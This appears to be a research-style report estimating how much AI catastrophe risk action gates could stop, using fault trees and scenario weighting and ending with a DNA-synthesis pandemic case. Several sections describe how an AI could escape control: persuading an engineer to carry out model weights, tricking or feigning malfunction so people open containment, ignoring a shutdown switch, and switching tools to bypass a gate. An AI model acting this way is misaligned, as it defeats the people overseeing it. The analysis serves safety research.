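# How much AI catastrophe risk could action gates intercept? Mapping published scenarios onto the channels they pass through

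## Catastrophe scenarios, actuation channels and action gates

An action gate is a check that every proposed action of a given kind must pass before it takes effect. AI safety researchers have proposed such gates to manage the risk from powerful AI systems whose motives and reasoning nobody can verify. The gates leave the system unchanged and check the most dangerous actions it can take. How much risk they would remove depends on how an AI catastrophe would happen.

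Suppose one AI agent designs a DNA sequence and orders it from a commercial supplier, while another gives a government minister bad advice. The DNA order is a single event with a customer, a sequence and a delivery address, and software can compare all of these with its records before anyone makes the DNA. A gate could also intercept the advice, which leaves the agent through a computer interface too, but it would receive only text. Whether the text is dangerous depends on facts about the world, on what the minister already believes and on what she does after reading it.

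The minister example is hypothetical, but the DNA order is close to routine. In *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (2026), language models generated short DNA strands intended to bind harmless human proteins, and a commercial firm made the strands under mandatory automated screening of customer and sequence. *BioFirewall* (2026) reports that suppliers generally compare orders with curated databases of sequences of concern, and that a federal framework brought this practice into United States policy in 2024. Suppliers can make the comparison without access to the model that wrote the sequence.

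In this report, a catastrophe scenario is a published account of how AI could lead to mass death, collapse or permanent loss of human control. A pathway is one chain of steps leading to the harm in a scenario, and a scenario may have several. An actuation channel is a route by which an AI system's output changes the world, such as a network request, a payment, a laboratory machine, a weapon or a human who acts on advice. The gateable share is the fraction of catastrophe risk, summed over all scenarios, that action gates would remove.

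### Guaranteed-safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out the most ambitious plan for a gate. It argues that tests can find failures but cannot show that none remain. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its precautions within a day of release. The paper proposes three components that together are meant to provide the kind of quantitative assurance that regulators demand of aircraft and nuclear plants.

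The world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world, including what the modellers are unsure about. The safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier establishes that the system, or a particular output, satisfies the specification relative to the world model. It may produce a formal proof or a bound on the probability of failure. The AI can remain a black box, since no output reaches the world unless it passes the verifier's check.

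DNA synthesis is one of Dalrymple and colleagues' worked examples. The specification rejects sequences that could help produce pathogens or toxins, the world model relates molecular structure to disease, and the system must verify that the risk of harmful use stays below a conservative bound. This requires a trustworthy model of which molecules make people ill, which is far more than today's database comparison requires. They also mention a much easier target, a synthesizer that provably cannot make certain listed pathogens, and count it among the tasks that need no complex specification.

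The verifier's guarantees are relative to the world model, and small errors in that model can add up over many steps. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A policy proven safe over n steps then stays safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε is one in a thousand (an illustrative number) and the plan runs for a thousand steps, this lower bound is about 37 percent. One remedy the framework offers is to deploy a system only for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or shut down.

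An obvious objection is that the world is too complicated to model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit. They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably would show that accurate models are possible. This last argument is weaker than it looks, because a verifier needs a model that humans can audit, and an accurate model inside a dangerous AI is no use if they cannot audit it. They also acknowledge that accuracy and interpretability may conflict when modelling human behaviour.

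For that case, it suggests that the world model list the things each person might do, without predicting which they will choose. The verifier must then show that the specification holds for every listed action. This works tolerably for pedestrians near a self-driving car. But if the model allows that the minister may do anything within her powers after reading a memo, hardly any memo will pass verification.

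Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a case similar to the minister's, a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. The rule needs a very detailed world model, because whether advice turns out to be harmful depends on many facts in complicated ways. One could instead forbid advice that the AI believes to be harmful, but that requires reading beliefs out of a black box. "Harm" also has borderline cases, and a measurable proxy for harm tends to diverge from actual harm once a capable system optimizes against it.

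Some proposals use an estimate where a proof is not feasible. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a "Scientist AI", a system that would estimate the probability that another AI's proposed action leads to harm, and would block the action if that probability exceeded a threshold. The effectiveness of this approach depends heavily on the threshold. In the simulations in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), one such guardrail brought deaths close to zero when the threshold was low enough, but left the probability of death high at a threshold of 0.1.

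Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) also funded the framework, setting out to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. The programme has since changed direction. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that general AI models were improving so fast that he no longer saw much value in paying a team to develop specialized ones. Nora Ammann, who had become director by May 2026, wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow had become less likely, and that the money would go towards tools for mathematical verification, with cybersecurity as the first application. Her judgement concerns the politics of adoption and leaves open whether a gatekeeper would work if governments wanted one.

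### Checking only the most consequential actions

A narrower plan checks only a few kinds of high-consequence action and does not need a model of the whole world. *Faramesh* (2026) distinguishes "reasoning space" from "execution space". Reasoning space covers the agent's planning and inference, which need not be trusted. Execution space is the external environment, where actions change records, allocate resources, move money or affect the physical world. The gate sits between the two.

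*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) describes an action gate modelled on how institutions treat doctors. No one monitors a physician's thoughts, but a prescription for a controlled drug needs paperwork. Similarly, the AI agent may plan as it likes but has no authority to carry out designated actions. To prescribe a drug, it declares its intent to a central hub and receives a unique identifier. It then collects signed statements from independent sources: the patient's record, a drug-interaction service and the register of licences. Each signature covers the identifier and an expiry time, so the agent cannot forge a statement or reuse an old one. The hub checks the signatures, applies a fixed rule to the facts and refuses by default.

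Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges several limits. Someone has to decide which actions count as high-risk, and the gate covers only those. A signed statement can be false. A fact can also change between the check and the action. The expiry time reduces this risk but does not eliminate it, so *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) requires the check and the effect to form one indivisible step. The most serious gap for catastrophe scenarios is that an agent can split a harmful goal into individually legitimate steps, all of which will pass the gate.

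A gate of this kind can enforce some rules more reliably than others. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) considers an assistant that sends email and makes payments. One rule caps the total that the assistant may transfer to any recipient in a day, and another forbids all sending once the user has withdrawn permission. A program can enforce both using the data in each action and a record of earlier ones. A third rule forbids the assistant from emailing personal information to anyone who is not on an approved list. A program can easily check the list, but a person or a model has to judge whether the text contains personal information, and will sometimes make mistakes.

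Ray proves that a gate acting before an irreversible step can stop every violation of a rule without disturbing compliant behaviour only if each violation shows up at a definite point in the record of actions and the gate can recognize that point. The rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" fails this condition because a confirmation could always still come. The gate therefore has no point at which to refuse, and it cannot recall a payment already made. When a rule needs a fallible judge, the operator can only trade missed violations against wrongly blocked actions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) counts "harmful" and "sensitive" among the terms that need such a judge, since their meaning depends on context that formal policy languages do not capture.

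The limit matters most where the text itself is the dangerous output. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) describes a gate with three phases, in which the model proposes an action, a fixed program decides whether to allow it, and a trusted adapter executes it if allowed. The model may still suggest unsafe actions in text, but the system does not execute them if the gate refuses. This is the right result for an agent that deletes files, but it offers no protection when an agent advises a minister, because the minister, not the system, carries out the suggestion.

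### Containment verification

A gate is software, so it can have bugs. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) aims to prove that a gate does what its designers intend, whatever the AI behind it does. The proof is about the agentic framework, the ordinary program that turns a language model's output into file reads, tool calls and other effects.

Moon and Varshney start by assuming nothing about the AI. They represent it as a procedure with no contents, which may return any value of a fixed type called Action, at every step and in any order. Software verification engineers call this a "havoc" assumption. It covers a benevolent AI, a scheming one and a random-number generator. The Action type does restrict the AI, because it lists the kinds of action the framework accepts, and the AI cannot submit anything else through that interface.

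The boundary policy is a condition Π(s, a, e, s′) that must hold at every step, where s is the state before the step, a is the action, e is the event at the boundary between the framework and the world, and s′ is the state after the step. If the framework rejects an action, e is an event with no effect. Moon and Varshney call a property "boundary-enforceable" when a checker can decide whether it holds from the action, the event it causes and the recorded state, without interpreting what the AI means.

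The proof then compares two machines. One is an abstract specification, simple enough to show that the policy holds for every possible sequence of actions. The other is a detailed model of how the framework operates. The two must start in matching states, and every step of the detailed machine must correspond to an abstract step with the same action and a matching event. Whenever the abstract step obeys its policy, the corresponding detailed step must obey its own. The soundness theorem follows from these conditions by induction: whatever the AI submits, the detailed machine never emits an event that breaks the policy. Dafny, a proof-checking tool, verified the argument.

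Moon and Varshney applied the method to PocketFlow, a deliberately small framework, and modelled its interface with four kinds of action. The verified policy lets an agent read files only inside its workspace, call only tools on an approved list and run only up to a fixed number of steps. Language models wrote the specifications and proofs, and Dafny accepted every final proof, taking 1.2 to 2.5 seconds per path through the program.

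These rules fall far short of "do not help to cause a pandemic". An approved list limits which tools the agent may call, but a harmful call to an approved tool passes unless the policy also constrains the call's contents. Moon and Varshney note that if the interface includes a general command line, the guarantee is only as good as the limits on that command line. They also found that a specification could pass every automated quality check while one of its safety clauses was empty. The template had no field for the effect the clause was meant to cover, so the clause matched nothing and the effect went unmonitored.

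Two exclusions matter more for catastrophe scenarios. The proof applies to a real deployment only if every external effect of the AI passes through the gate, an assumption Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity. The theorem does not cover direct system calls, operating system bugs or hardware faults, for which they recommend ordinary sandboxing. The method also excludes content by design, because judging truthfulness, deception and manipulation requires somebody to interpret the output.

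Even so, Moon and Varshney argue that some of the most critical threats from very advanced AI, including theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), irreversible financial actions and tampering with monitoring systems, all decompose into actions at the boundary. They add that greater capability does not weaken the guarantee, but this is true only to the extent that effect exclusivity holds. The decomposition also misses at least one route to theft. If an AI persuades an engineer to copy the weights onto a laptop, the weights are still stolen, but only a message has crossed the boundary.

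### A working list of channels

No standard list of actuation channels seems to exist. Moon and Varshney name network traffic, money, files, databases and training infrastructure, and *Faramesh* adds physical interaction. The list below, made for this reference, extends theirs.

| Channel | What a gate could check | What it would tend to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Software and networks | Network requests, deletions, changes to databases | Effects hidden inside a general-purpose command |
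| Money and contracts | Transfers, purchases, signatures | A lawful purchase with a harmful purpose |
| Laboratories and factories | Synthesis orders, machine runs | Equipment that no provider supervises |
| Vehicles, machines and weapons | Commands to move, start or fire | Harm from refusing a command at the wrong moment |
| Speech to humans | Recipient, volume, forbidden strings | Whether the message is true, and what it leads people to do |
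| Work inside an AI developer | Access to weights, changes to training or monitoring code | Research that looks sound and contains a deliberate flaw |
| The sum of many ordinary acts | Running totals | Harm that no counter measures |

A gate on one channel does not cover the others. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026) applies a single policy to actions that agents take through screens, programming interfaces and tools, but it needs a separate interception point for each.

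The assumption that refusing an action is safe holds fairly well in other channels, but not for vehicles and machines. Ray's theorem treats a blocked action as having no external effect. That is usually true of a blocked payment, but a car whose controller stops at speed is a hazard. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want a trustworthy backup controller that can bring the system to a safe state.

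Gates can limit the sum of many ordinary acts in some cases. Ray's daily cap on transfers limits a total, and it works because money is countable and one record holds all the transfers. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends something similar for DNA, with screening that aggregates related orders. But if a thousand companies each hand a few more decisions to AI systems every month, no shared record tracks the total, and nobody has agreed on a limit.

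### A test of gateability

The following test is also this reference's own. A pathway is gateable to the extent that it meets three conditions.

- Mediation: the harm passes through a discrete act at an interface where a checker stands.
- Decidability: the checker can judge the act from its content and the known state.
- No open substitute: no equivalent ungated route leads to the same harm.

The mediation and decidability conditions apply to a single pathway what Moon and Varshney require of a framework and a policy. The condition on substitutes goes further than effect exclusivity, which concerns the exits of one AI system. A developer could in principle achieve effect exclusivity for that system while the same harm remained possible through another company's model, another supplier or a human helper. Substitution, the switch to an ungated route when one route is gated, can also make gates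 harder to evaluate. Ray shows that once a gate starts to block actions, the agent's later proposals may change, so records of an ungated agent may not predict how well the gate will perform.

The DNA order meets the mediation condition wherever a commercial supplier makes the DNA. It does fairly well on decidability, because a program can match a listed sequence. However, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that existing screening did not reliably detect variants of dangerous proteins produced with AI design tools, though revised screening did substantially better. The order does worse on substitutes, because benchtop synthesizers let a laboratory make DNA on its own premises, outside the supplier's checks on sequences and customers. A gate at the supplier therefore covers the pathway only if the benchtop machines also have one.

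The minister's case does badly throughout. Her memo crosses an interface, but the harmful act is her decision, which she makes elsewhere. One could check the decision itself, as cabinets, parliaments and courts already roughly do, but their members would face the same policy question she did, perhaps with help from the same AI.

Decidability is worse. A gate in Salfeld-Nebgen's style could demand a signed source for every statistic in the memo, which would catch invented figures but not true ones chosen to mislead. Substitutes are also easy to find, since the minister can consult another model, or a human adviser who has consulted one. Ray's statistical guarantee allows a gate to meet its safety target by refusing everything, which would protect the minister from bad memos but leave her with no AI adviser.

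## How a gateable share is calculated

The gateability test applies to one pathway at a time, but a gateable share has to combine many pathways, some much likelier than others and some with steps in common. Nuclear engineers have a similar problem. A reactor can fail in many ways, and before they spend money on a better pump, they want to know how much of the total risk depends on it. Their method also applies to action gates. The one important difference is that an actor blocked by a gate may look for another pathway.

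### Fault trees and cut sets

The United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) defines a fault tree as a deductive logic diagram of the failures that can lead to one undesired event. The analyst puts this "top event" at the top and works downwards, asking at each level what could cause the event above. An AND junction means all the events below it must occur, and an OR junction means one is enough. Engineers call these junctions gates, but they are unrelated to action gates. The tree ends in basic events for which failure data exist, such as a pump that does not start or an operator who does not open a valve.

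A cut set is a set of basic events that together cause the top event. It is minimal if removing any one event leaves the rest insufficient to cause it. A fault tree can therefore be rewritten as a list of minimal cut sets, each describing one way the failure can happen.

The theft of model weights is a simple example, here with invented numbers. The top event is that a copy of the weights leaves the developer and nobody stops it. This happens if the AI sends the weights out over the network (event A) or persuades an engineer to carry them out (event B), and the security staff fail to notice in time (event C). The minimal cut sets are {A, C} and {B, C}. If the three events are independent, with probabilities of 0.04, 0.01 and 0.5, the first cut set has a probability of 0.02 and the second 0.005. The top event has a probability of 0.0248, slightly less than the sum of 0.025, because the sum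 counts cases where all three events happen twice.

The Fussell-Vesely importance measure shows how much a single event contributes. PTC's *Fussell-Vesely Importance Measure*, a page in a manual for reliability software, defines it as the probability that any cut set containing the event occurs, divided by the probability of the top event. For the network route this is 0.02 / 0.0248, or about 81 percent. For the persuaded engineer it is about 20 percent, and for the inattentive security staff it is 100 percent, since every theft requires their failure. The figures add up to more than 100 percent because each theft needs two events and counts towards both.

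If a perfect action gate is placed on the network, event A can no longer happen. The cut set {A, C} therefore can't occur either, even though the gate does nothing about the security staff. With perfect gates, the gateable share is the fraction of risk carried by cut sets that contain at least one gated event. A gate needs to block only one step in a pathway, even if the pathway has a dozen.

The rule is an approximation, however. The exact share is

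1 − P(some cut set without a gated event occurs) / P(some cut set occurs).

In the example this comes to about 80 percent, so the difference hardly matters, but it matters much more when the events are common. If A, B and C each have a probability of 0.5, the Fussell-Vesely importance of the network route is 67 percent, but a perfect gate on that route removes only 33 percent of the risk, because in half of the cases where the gate blocks a theft over the network, the engineer carries the weights out anyway.

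*Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), a letter from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to the chairman of the NRC, names Fussell-Vesely as one of two measures in common use and lists several limitations. One is that engineers typically calculate importance for single components, although a group may matter even when none of its members does individually. The same limitation applies to gates. Suppose a second gate could stop the engineer in the version of the example where every event has a probability of 0.5. Either gate alone would remove a third of the risk, but together they would remove all of it, so one cannot assess gates separately and add up the results.

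The committee also warns that an incomplete risk model distorts the results, for example if it treats fires or human performance poorly. This is probably the most serious limitation for AI. Someone who forgot that engineers could be persuaded would draw a tree with a single cut set and calculate a gateable share of 100 percent. The *CSA Tutorial* (2026) from EPRI, an electricity industry research institute, advises engineers to read through the cut sets, ask whether each should cause the top event, and look for anything missing. This is sensible advice for a power plant, where engineers have a list of the parts, but nobody has a similar list of the ways an AI could influence the world.

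According to the committee, some plant operators use no importance measures and work instead from success paths, the combinations that prevent the top event. The equivalent for gates is a set of gates that can block at least one event in every cut set. If any cut set contains no event that a gate could block, gates cannot entirely prevent the catastrophe.

### A fault tree for superintelligence

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, applied this method to one kind of AI catastrophe. In their scenario humans build a "seed AI" that can improve itself. Through successive versions it becomes a superintelligence, an AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. It then gains a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough power to dominate the world, and uses it to cause a catastrophe such as human extinction. Six conditions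 must all hold:

- Self-improvement can produce a superintelligence at all.
- Humans build a seed AI.
- Containment fails.
- Human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail.
- The AI does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters the AI from acting on unsafe goals.

Barrett and Baum break down the second, third and fourth conditions. A seed AI might have a novel design, emulate a whole human brain, or take some other form. The branch on goal safety distinguishes attempts that rely on mathematical proof, attempts that train the AI towards safe goals while it improves itself, and other attempts. Each type of attempt can fail in five ways: nobody tries it, the theory is wrong, the implementation has a bug, an adversary interferes, or something else goes wrong. Each failure can occur before or during self-improvement, so this branch has 30 basic events.

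An action gate belongs under containment because it would be a form of what Barrett and Baum call confinement, a restriction built into the AI system's hardware or software that limits its effect on the rest of the world. Since all six conditions must hold for a catastrophe, containment has a Fussell-Vesely importance of 100 percent, meaning that perfect containment everywhere would remove all the risk in the model. Perfect goal safety would do the same, as would a guarantee that nobody ever builds a seed AI. The top of the tree therefore gives no reason to prefer one safeguard to another, since that depends on how likely each is to work.

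The containment branch gives some idea of how a gate could fail. Containment of a superintelligence fails if the developers use none or if the AI escapes. Likewise, a gate intercepts nothing if developers do not install it. Barrett and Baum take several examples of escape from the philosopher Nick Bostrom: the AI persuades or tricks the people who can release it, affects the outside world in a way the designers did not foresee, or pretends to malfunction so that people switch the containment off for a while. An unforeseen route bypasses the gate, so effect exclusivity fails, while in the other two examples people open the gate themselves.

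The branch is also ambiguous in a way that would change the answer. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if the limits on self-improvement fail "or" if the containment of the resulting superintelligence fails. In the next sentence, they write that the superintelligence gains its advantage if the AI takes off "and" nobody contains it. If both failures are required, which makes more sense, a gate around the finished superintelligence can still prevent the catastrophe. If either is enough, the gate can't prevent it once the limits on self-improvement have failed.

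In another part of the tree, Barrett and Baum say they do not know which junction is right. Developers might build four types of safety measure into a seed AI, including safe goals, stable goals and openness to later training. Any one of them might be enough, or all four might be necessary. The diagram therefore labels these junctions "AND/OR?", and Barrett and Baum suggest that a later model could assign a probability to each possibility. Suppose each measure fails independently with a probability of 0.5 (an invented figure). The whole effort then fails about 6 percent of the time if any one measure is enough, and about 94 percent of the time if all four are necessary.

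Barrett and Baum treat every variable in their tree as either true or false and assign no probabilities, because many of the parameters are highly uncertain and rigorous estimates would have required much more research. They call quantification an important task for future work. Probabilities alone would not yield a gateable share, though, because the tree covers the AI's origin, containment and goals but not its actuation channels, which are the payments, machines or messages through which the AI would gain power.

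The top event is also narrower than catastrophe in the sense used here. Barrett and Baum assume, without endorsing the view, that humanity losing control of its destiny is not in itself a catastrophe. If permanent loss of control does count, the first three conditions are arguably enough to cause the top event, and safe goals no longer prevent it.

### Actions that nobody takes

Some accidents happen because a necessary action never comes. Fault trees can include such omissions, as the example of the operator and the valve shows, but the analyst has to think of them. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from safety-critical industries, makes the analyst look for them systematically. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, adapt it to AI systems. (The first author is Steve Barrett, whereas Anthony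 Barrett co-wrote the fault tree.)

STPA has four steps. The analyst first names the losses to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them, and then models who or what controls what, including the commands sent down and the feedback sent back. Third, the analyst asks how each command could be unsafe, and fourth, what could cause that. The causes need not include a broken part, since accidents can happen even when every component works as intended.

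The third step uses four standard questions, one for each way a command can be unsafe: it isn't given when it is needed, it is given when it isn't needed, it comes at the wrong time, or it lasts for the wrong length of time. If an AI system operates an electricity grid, a gate can refuse an unnecessary command to disconnect a city, and it may also be able to refuse a command that comes too early. But if the AI never proposes to disconnect a burning power line, the gate has nothing to check, and if the proposal comes an hour late, refusing it makes matters worse.

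Barrett and colleagues give an example closer to catastrophe. A human operator has a switch that should stop the AI, but the AI has goals its designer did not intend and obeys commands only when they do not interfere with those goals. The failure is that the AI does not shut down. A gate on its outgoing actions could limit the damage while it keeps running, but cannot shut it down.

A designer can sometimes turn an omission into an action. If an AI system must obtain a new permit every hour to keep running, a missing safety report becomes a reason to refuse the next permit. Dalrymple and colleagues' time-limited deployments use the same idea. It works where stopping the system is safe, which is much less clear for a system running an electricity grid than for a chatbot.

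Omissions therefore count as ungated events in a gateable share. A cut set of only omissions adds nothing to the share, however good the gates are. If a cut set requires both a dangerous action and an omission, a gate can still break it by blocking the action.

STPA lists hazards and their causes without assigning probabilities. Barrett and colleagues mention literature that rejects classic probabilistic frameworks for loss of control in complex systems that include AI. Barrett and Baum argue instead that uncertainty about the parameters is a reason to quantify carefully, not to refrain. Invented precision can mislead, but anyone who funds gates instead of other safeguards is already judging how much of the risk gates could intercept, and a calculation at least opens that judgement to criticism. STPA also has gaps here, since Barrett and colleagues' study covers only a simple arrangement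 in which humans control a process that contains an AI. It leaves out systems of many interacting agents, AI that improves itself and cases with no single controller.

### Three measures of the share

"How much of the risk could gates stop?" can mean at least three things. The simplest measure is a count: in how many scenarios does any pathway pass through a gate? The weighted share adds up the scenario weights (the fractions of total risk) of those same scenarios. The effective share also considers how well the gates work. It multiplies each scenario's weight by its interception rate, the fraction of the scenario's risk that the gates remove, and adds up the products:

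effective share = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

where w is the weight of a scenario and r its interception rate. The following example is invented, and nobody should read its numbers as estimates.

| Scenario | Weight | Interception rate | Weight × rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.24 |
| Cyberattack | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| Takeover by an AI | 0.30 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| Gradual loss of human influence | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
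| Total | 1.00 | | 0.40 |

Gates play some part in three of the four scenarios, so the count is 75 percent. The weighted share is 80 percent, which is the portion of the risk that gates bear on. The effective share is only 40 percent, so 60 percent of the risk would remain with gates in place. Advocates and critics of gates could therefore both cite accurate figures to support their views.

The effective share corresponds to the gateable share. The count and the weighted share can both rise when someone installs a gate that never stops anything. The weighted share is still useful as a ceiling, because in the example even flawless gates in the first three scenarios could not raise the effective share above 80 percent. But it counts a whole scenario if any of its pathways has a gate, so it overstates what perfect gates on the existing channels would achieve when other pathways in that scenario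 are ungated.

The same interception rate can describe different situations. The 0.8 for the pandemic might mean that every pathway has gates but they miss a fifth of the dangerous actions. It might also mean that the gates are perfect but a fifth of the risk comes through pathways that have none. Better software would help only in the first case.

The result also depends heavily on the weights. Moving 0.10 of weight from the pandemic to the gradual loss of influence lowers the effective share from 40 to 32 percent, even though the gates are the same. Experts who agree about the engineering could still disagree about the share because they fear different catastrophes. A different list of scenarios would change the weights, and a more capable AI would change the interception rates.

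### Substitution

A fault tree for a reactor treats the probability of each basic event as fixed, because repairing one pump does not make another more likely to break. But an adversary who meets a gate may try another route, so the gate can raise the probability of an ungated event.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two routes lead to a pandemic and a perfect gate stands on one of them. If the cause is an accident, the share the gate stops depends only on how often accidents take each route. If 80 percent of accidents would take the gated route, the gate stops that 80 percent, and accidents on the other route remain as frequent as before.

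An adversary compares the routes. Suppose his probability of success is 0.10 on the first route and 0.07 on the second. Without a gate, he takes the first. If a gate closes it, he takes the second, and his probability of success falls by 30 percent, which is the interception rate. If 0.3 replaces the 0.8 in the table, the pandemic contributes 0.09 instead of 0.24, and the effective share for all four scenarios drops from 40 to 25 percent.

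The general formula for an adversary who knows the gates is

r = 1 − (best chance of success with the gates) / (best chance of success without them).

If the second route is as likely to succeed as the first, the interception rate is zero, however well the gate works. The formula can also help decide which gate to spend money on. Suppose the gate on the first route lets through a tenth of attempts and a new gate on the second lets through half. The adversary's chances of success are then 0.01 and 0.035, so he takes the second route, and the interception rate is 65 percent. Reducing the first gate's leakage from a tenth to a hundredth would not change that rate, because he does not use that route.

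This adversary is unusually well informed. A real one may not know about the gate, may waste his only attempt on it, or may lack the skills for the alternative. A gate may also delay him long enough for someone to notice him. The interception rate for an adversary therefore lies between the formula's result and the rate if he never changed his plans.

The line between accident and adversary is also less clear for AI agents than for people. When a gate refuses an action, an agent with no harmful purpose may still try another tool to finish its task. Because this could bypass the gate, the interception rate for such agents may be closer to that for adversaries than for accidents.

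*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that any barrier that blocks an essential step can reduce the risk of one pathway, but a claim about overall risk must also account for alternative routes and shared vulnerabilities. Shared vulnerabilities matter when several gates stand on the same route. Two independent checks that each miss one dangerous action in ten will together miss one in a hundred, but if both consult the same incomplete database, they may still miss one in ten.

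### No published estimate

A short search found no published estimate of the gateable share, but one may exist. The components exist separately, as models of pathways, estimates for particular risks, and proofs about particular gates.

Sienicki and Sienicki (October 2026) use a similar method. They trace how AI could contribute to human extinction, irreversible collapse or permanent disempowerment, and ask at each step which barrier could interrupt the process. They distinguish four mechanisms: an AI with the wrong objectives, harmful use by people, failures within organizations and competitive pressure. For each they give a schematic risk score that depends on factors such as the system's capability, its access to the outside world and the weakness of the safeguards. But they don't specify how the score depends on these factors, they state that the scores are not probabilities, and they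 decline to estimate the probability of any existential outcome.

They also object to multiplying all the factors together, because a single zero factor would make the total risk zero. But a system with no direct access to tools, for example, can still cause harm through people who act on what it writes. The objection applies to any estimate that treats control over an AI's tools as control over all its effects.

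The Sienickis do offer an accounting identity, which divides the probability of a permanent loss into two parts:

P(permanent loss) = P(catastrophe) × P(permanent loss, given the catastrophe) + P(permanent loss without such a catastrophe)

The second part allows for a gradual loss of influence without any disaster. The first part complicates the gateable share because, as the Sienickis point out, a safeguard may mainly prevent the catastrophes from which humanity would have recovered. In an extreme example with invented numbers, a catastrophe has a probability of 10 percent and one in five catastrophes is permanent. Gates that prevent half of all catastrophes, but only recoverable ones, reduce the probability of a catastrophe to 5 percent and leave the probability of a permanent one at 2 percent. The gateable share is then 50 percent for someone who wants to prevent mass death and zero for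 someone who cares only about permanent loss.

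## An engineered pandemic and the gate at the DNA synthesizer

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) made an early attempt to match gates to one catastrophe scenario, which they took from the Center for AI Safety, a research organization. In the scenario, a terrorist group uses an advanced AI to design a virus and plan its production, then hires a laboratory to make it. The group releases the virus with AI-controlled drones, and social media bots spread the group's message after the attack.

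Tegmark and Omohundro argue that gates could stop this attack at every stage. Design software would produce a design only with a proof that it is safe for humans. Data-center chips would run only programs certified as safe, and chip factories would sell only chips with suitable safety checks. DNA synthesizers and drones would not operate without a proof of safety. Bots could no longer flood social media, because every account would require proof that it belonged to a human.

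They would enforce these rules with "provable contracts", meaning secure hardware that checks whether an action complies with a formal rule before a machine carries it out. They argue that this can work because even a superintelligent AI cannot prove a false theorem, and a simple, cheap device can check a proof however hard it was to find. They would protect nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories first, and then the chips that run advanced AI, the factories that make them and the supply chains behind them.

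The table below applies the three conditions for gateability to each link. The ratings were made for this reference and are rough.

| Link | Mediation | Decidability | No open substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | Good on a hosted service | Poor if the rule is "safe for humans" | Poor, since people can download other models |
| Data-center chips | Good on chips with the lock | Good for a certificate, poor for what a user does with a certified program | Fair, since older chips and small computers have no lock |
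| Chip factories | Good, since few factories make advanced chips | Good, since a chip either has the lock or lacks it | Poor for years, because of the chips already sold |
| DNA synthesizers | Good | Depends on the rule | Fair, since some suppliers and machines have no gate |
| Drones | Good | Fair for location, poor for purpose | Poor, since the stage does not require a drone |
| Persuasive bots | Good on a large platform | Good for identity, poor for content | Fair, since humans can post too |

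Some of these gates would do little against the pandemic itself. The bots post only after the release, so no minimal cut set for mass death includes them, and even a perfect gate on social media would not prevent any infections. The drone gate would stop only a group that depends on drones. A chip factory can check that a chip has a lock, but not what will run on it years later. The factory gate matters because the data-center gate depends on locked chips, and both become less useful as capable models get smaller. Omohundro himself has since warned that models small enough to run on a phone may be powerful enough to cause harm.

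The remaining steps are design and synthesis. A design is information, which someone with a copy of a suitable model can produce on a private computer. Synthesis is the best place in the chain for a gate because it turns that information into a physical substance, which takes a machine, materials and usually a supplier.

A gate at the synthesizer also has an advantage over one built around the AI, because it would receive the same order whether it came from an AI agent, a person or a person with an AI adviser. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes a biological pathway in which a malicious person uses a design tool to help design, produce and release a pathogen. Chin classifies the acting entity as human, with the AI making some steps easier. In that case, a gate on the AI system's own actions, such as the one Moon and Varshney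 verified, would have only a conversation to check.

### What could a synthesizer prove?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used tool for testing software, likes formal verification but thinks its advocates promise too much. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he says that proving a DNA sequence is safe for humans would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Biologists do not yet know what much of the genetic material in the human body does, and the proof would also need quantum chemistry. His more general objection to guaranteed-safe AI is that a world model only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the model matches the world.

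Andrew Dickson, another critic, compares the task with what biologists can simulate today. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a minimal cell made of two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and the effects of a virus can take years to appear. Dickson also asks how anyone would know that the machine on the laboratory bench matches the one described in the proof. Someone would have to keep inspecting its circuits for defects and back doors.

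I think these objections succeed against the 2023 proposal as written, since it asks for proofs that designs are safe for humans.

Tegmark and Omohundro compare their scheme to drug approval, but the comparison supports the critics' argument. Regulators require clinical trials because nobody can deduce a drug's safety from its structure.

Omohundro has since defended a more modest gate. A biosafety board would decide in advance which sequences are safe and cryptographically sign each one, and the synthesizer would refuse to make any others. He says that he and Tegmark never meant the machine to work out which sequences are harmless. With this design, the proof would only have to show that the machine cannot make a sequence without a valid signature. Sensors would detect tampering and erase the machine's cryptographic keys, which would disable it.

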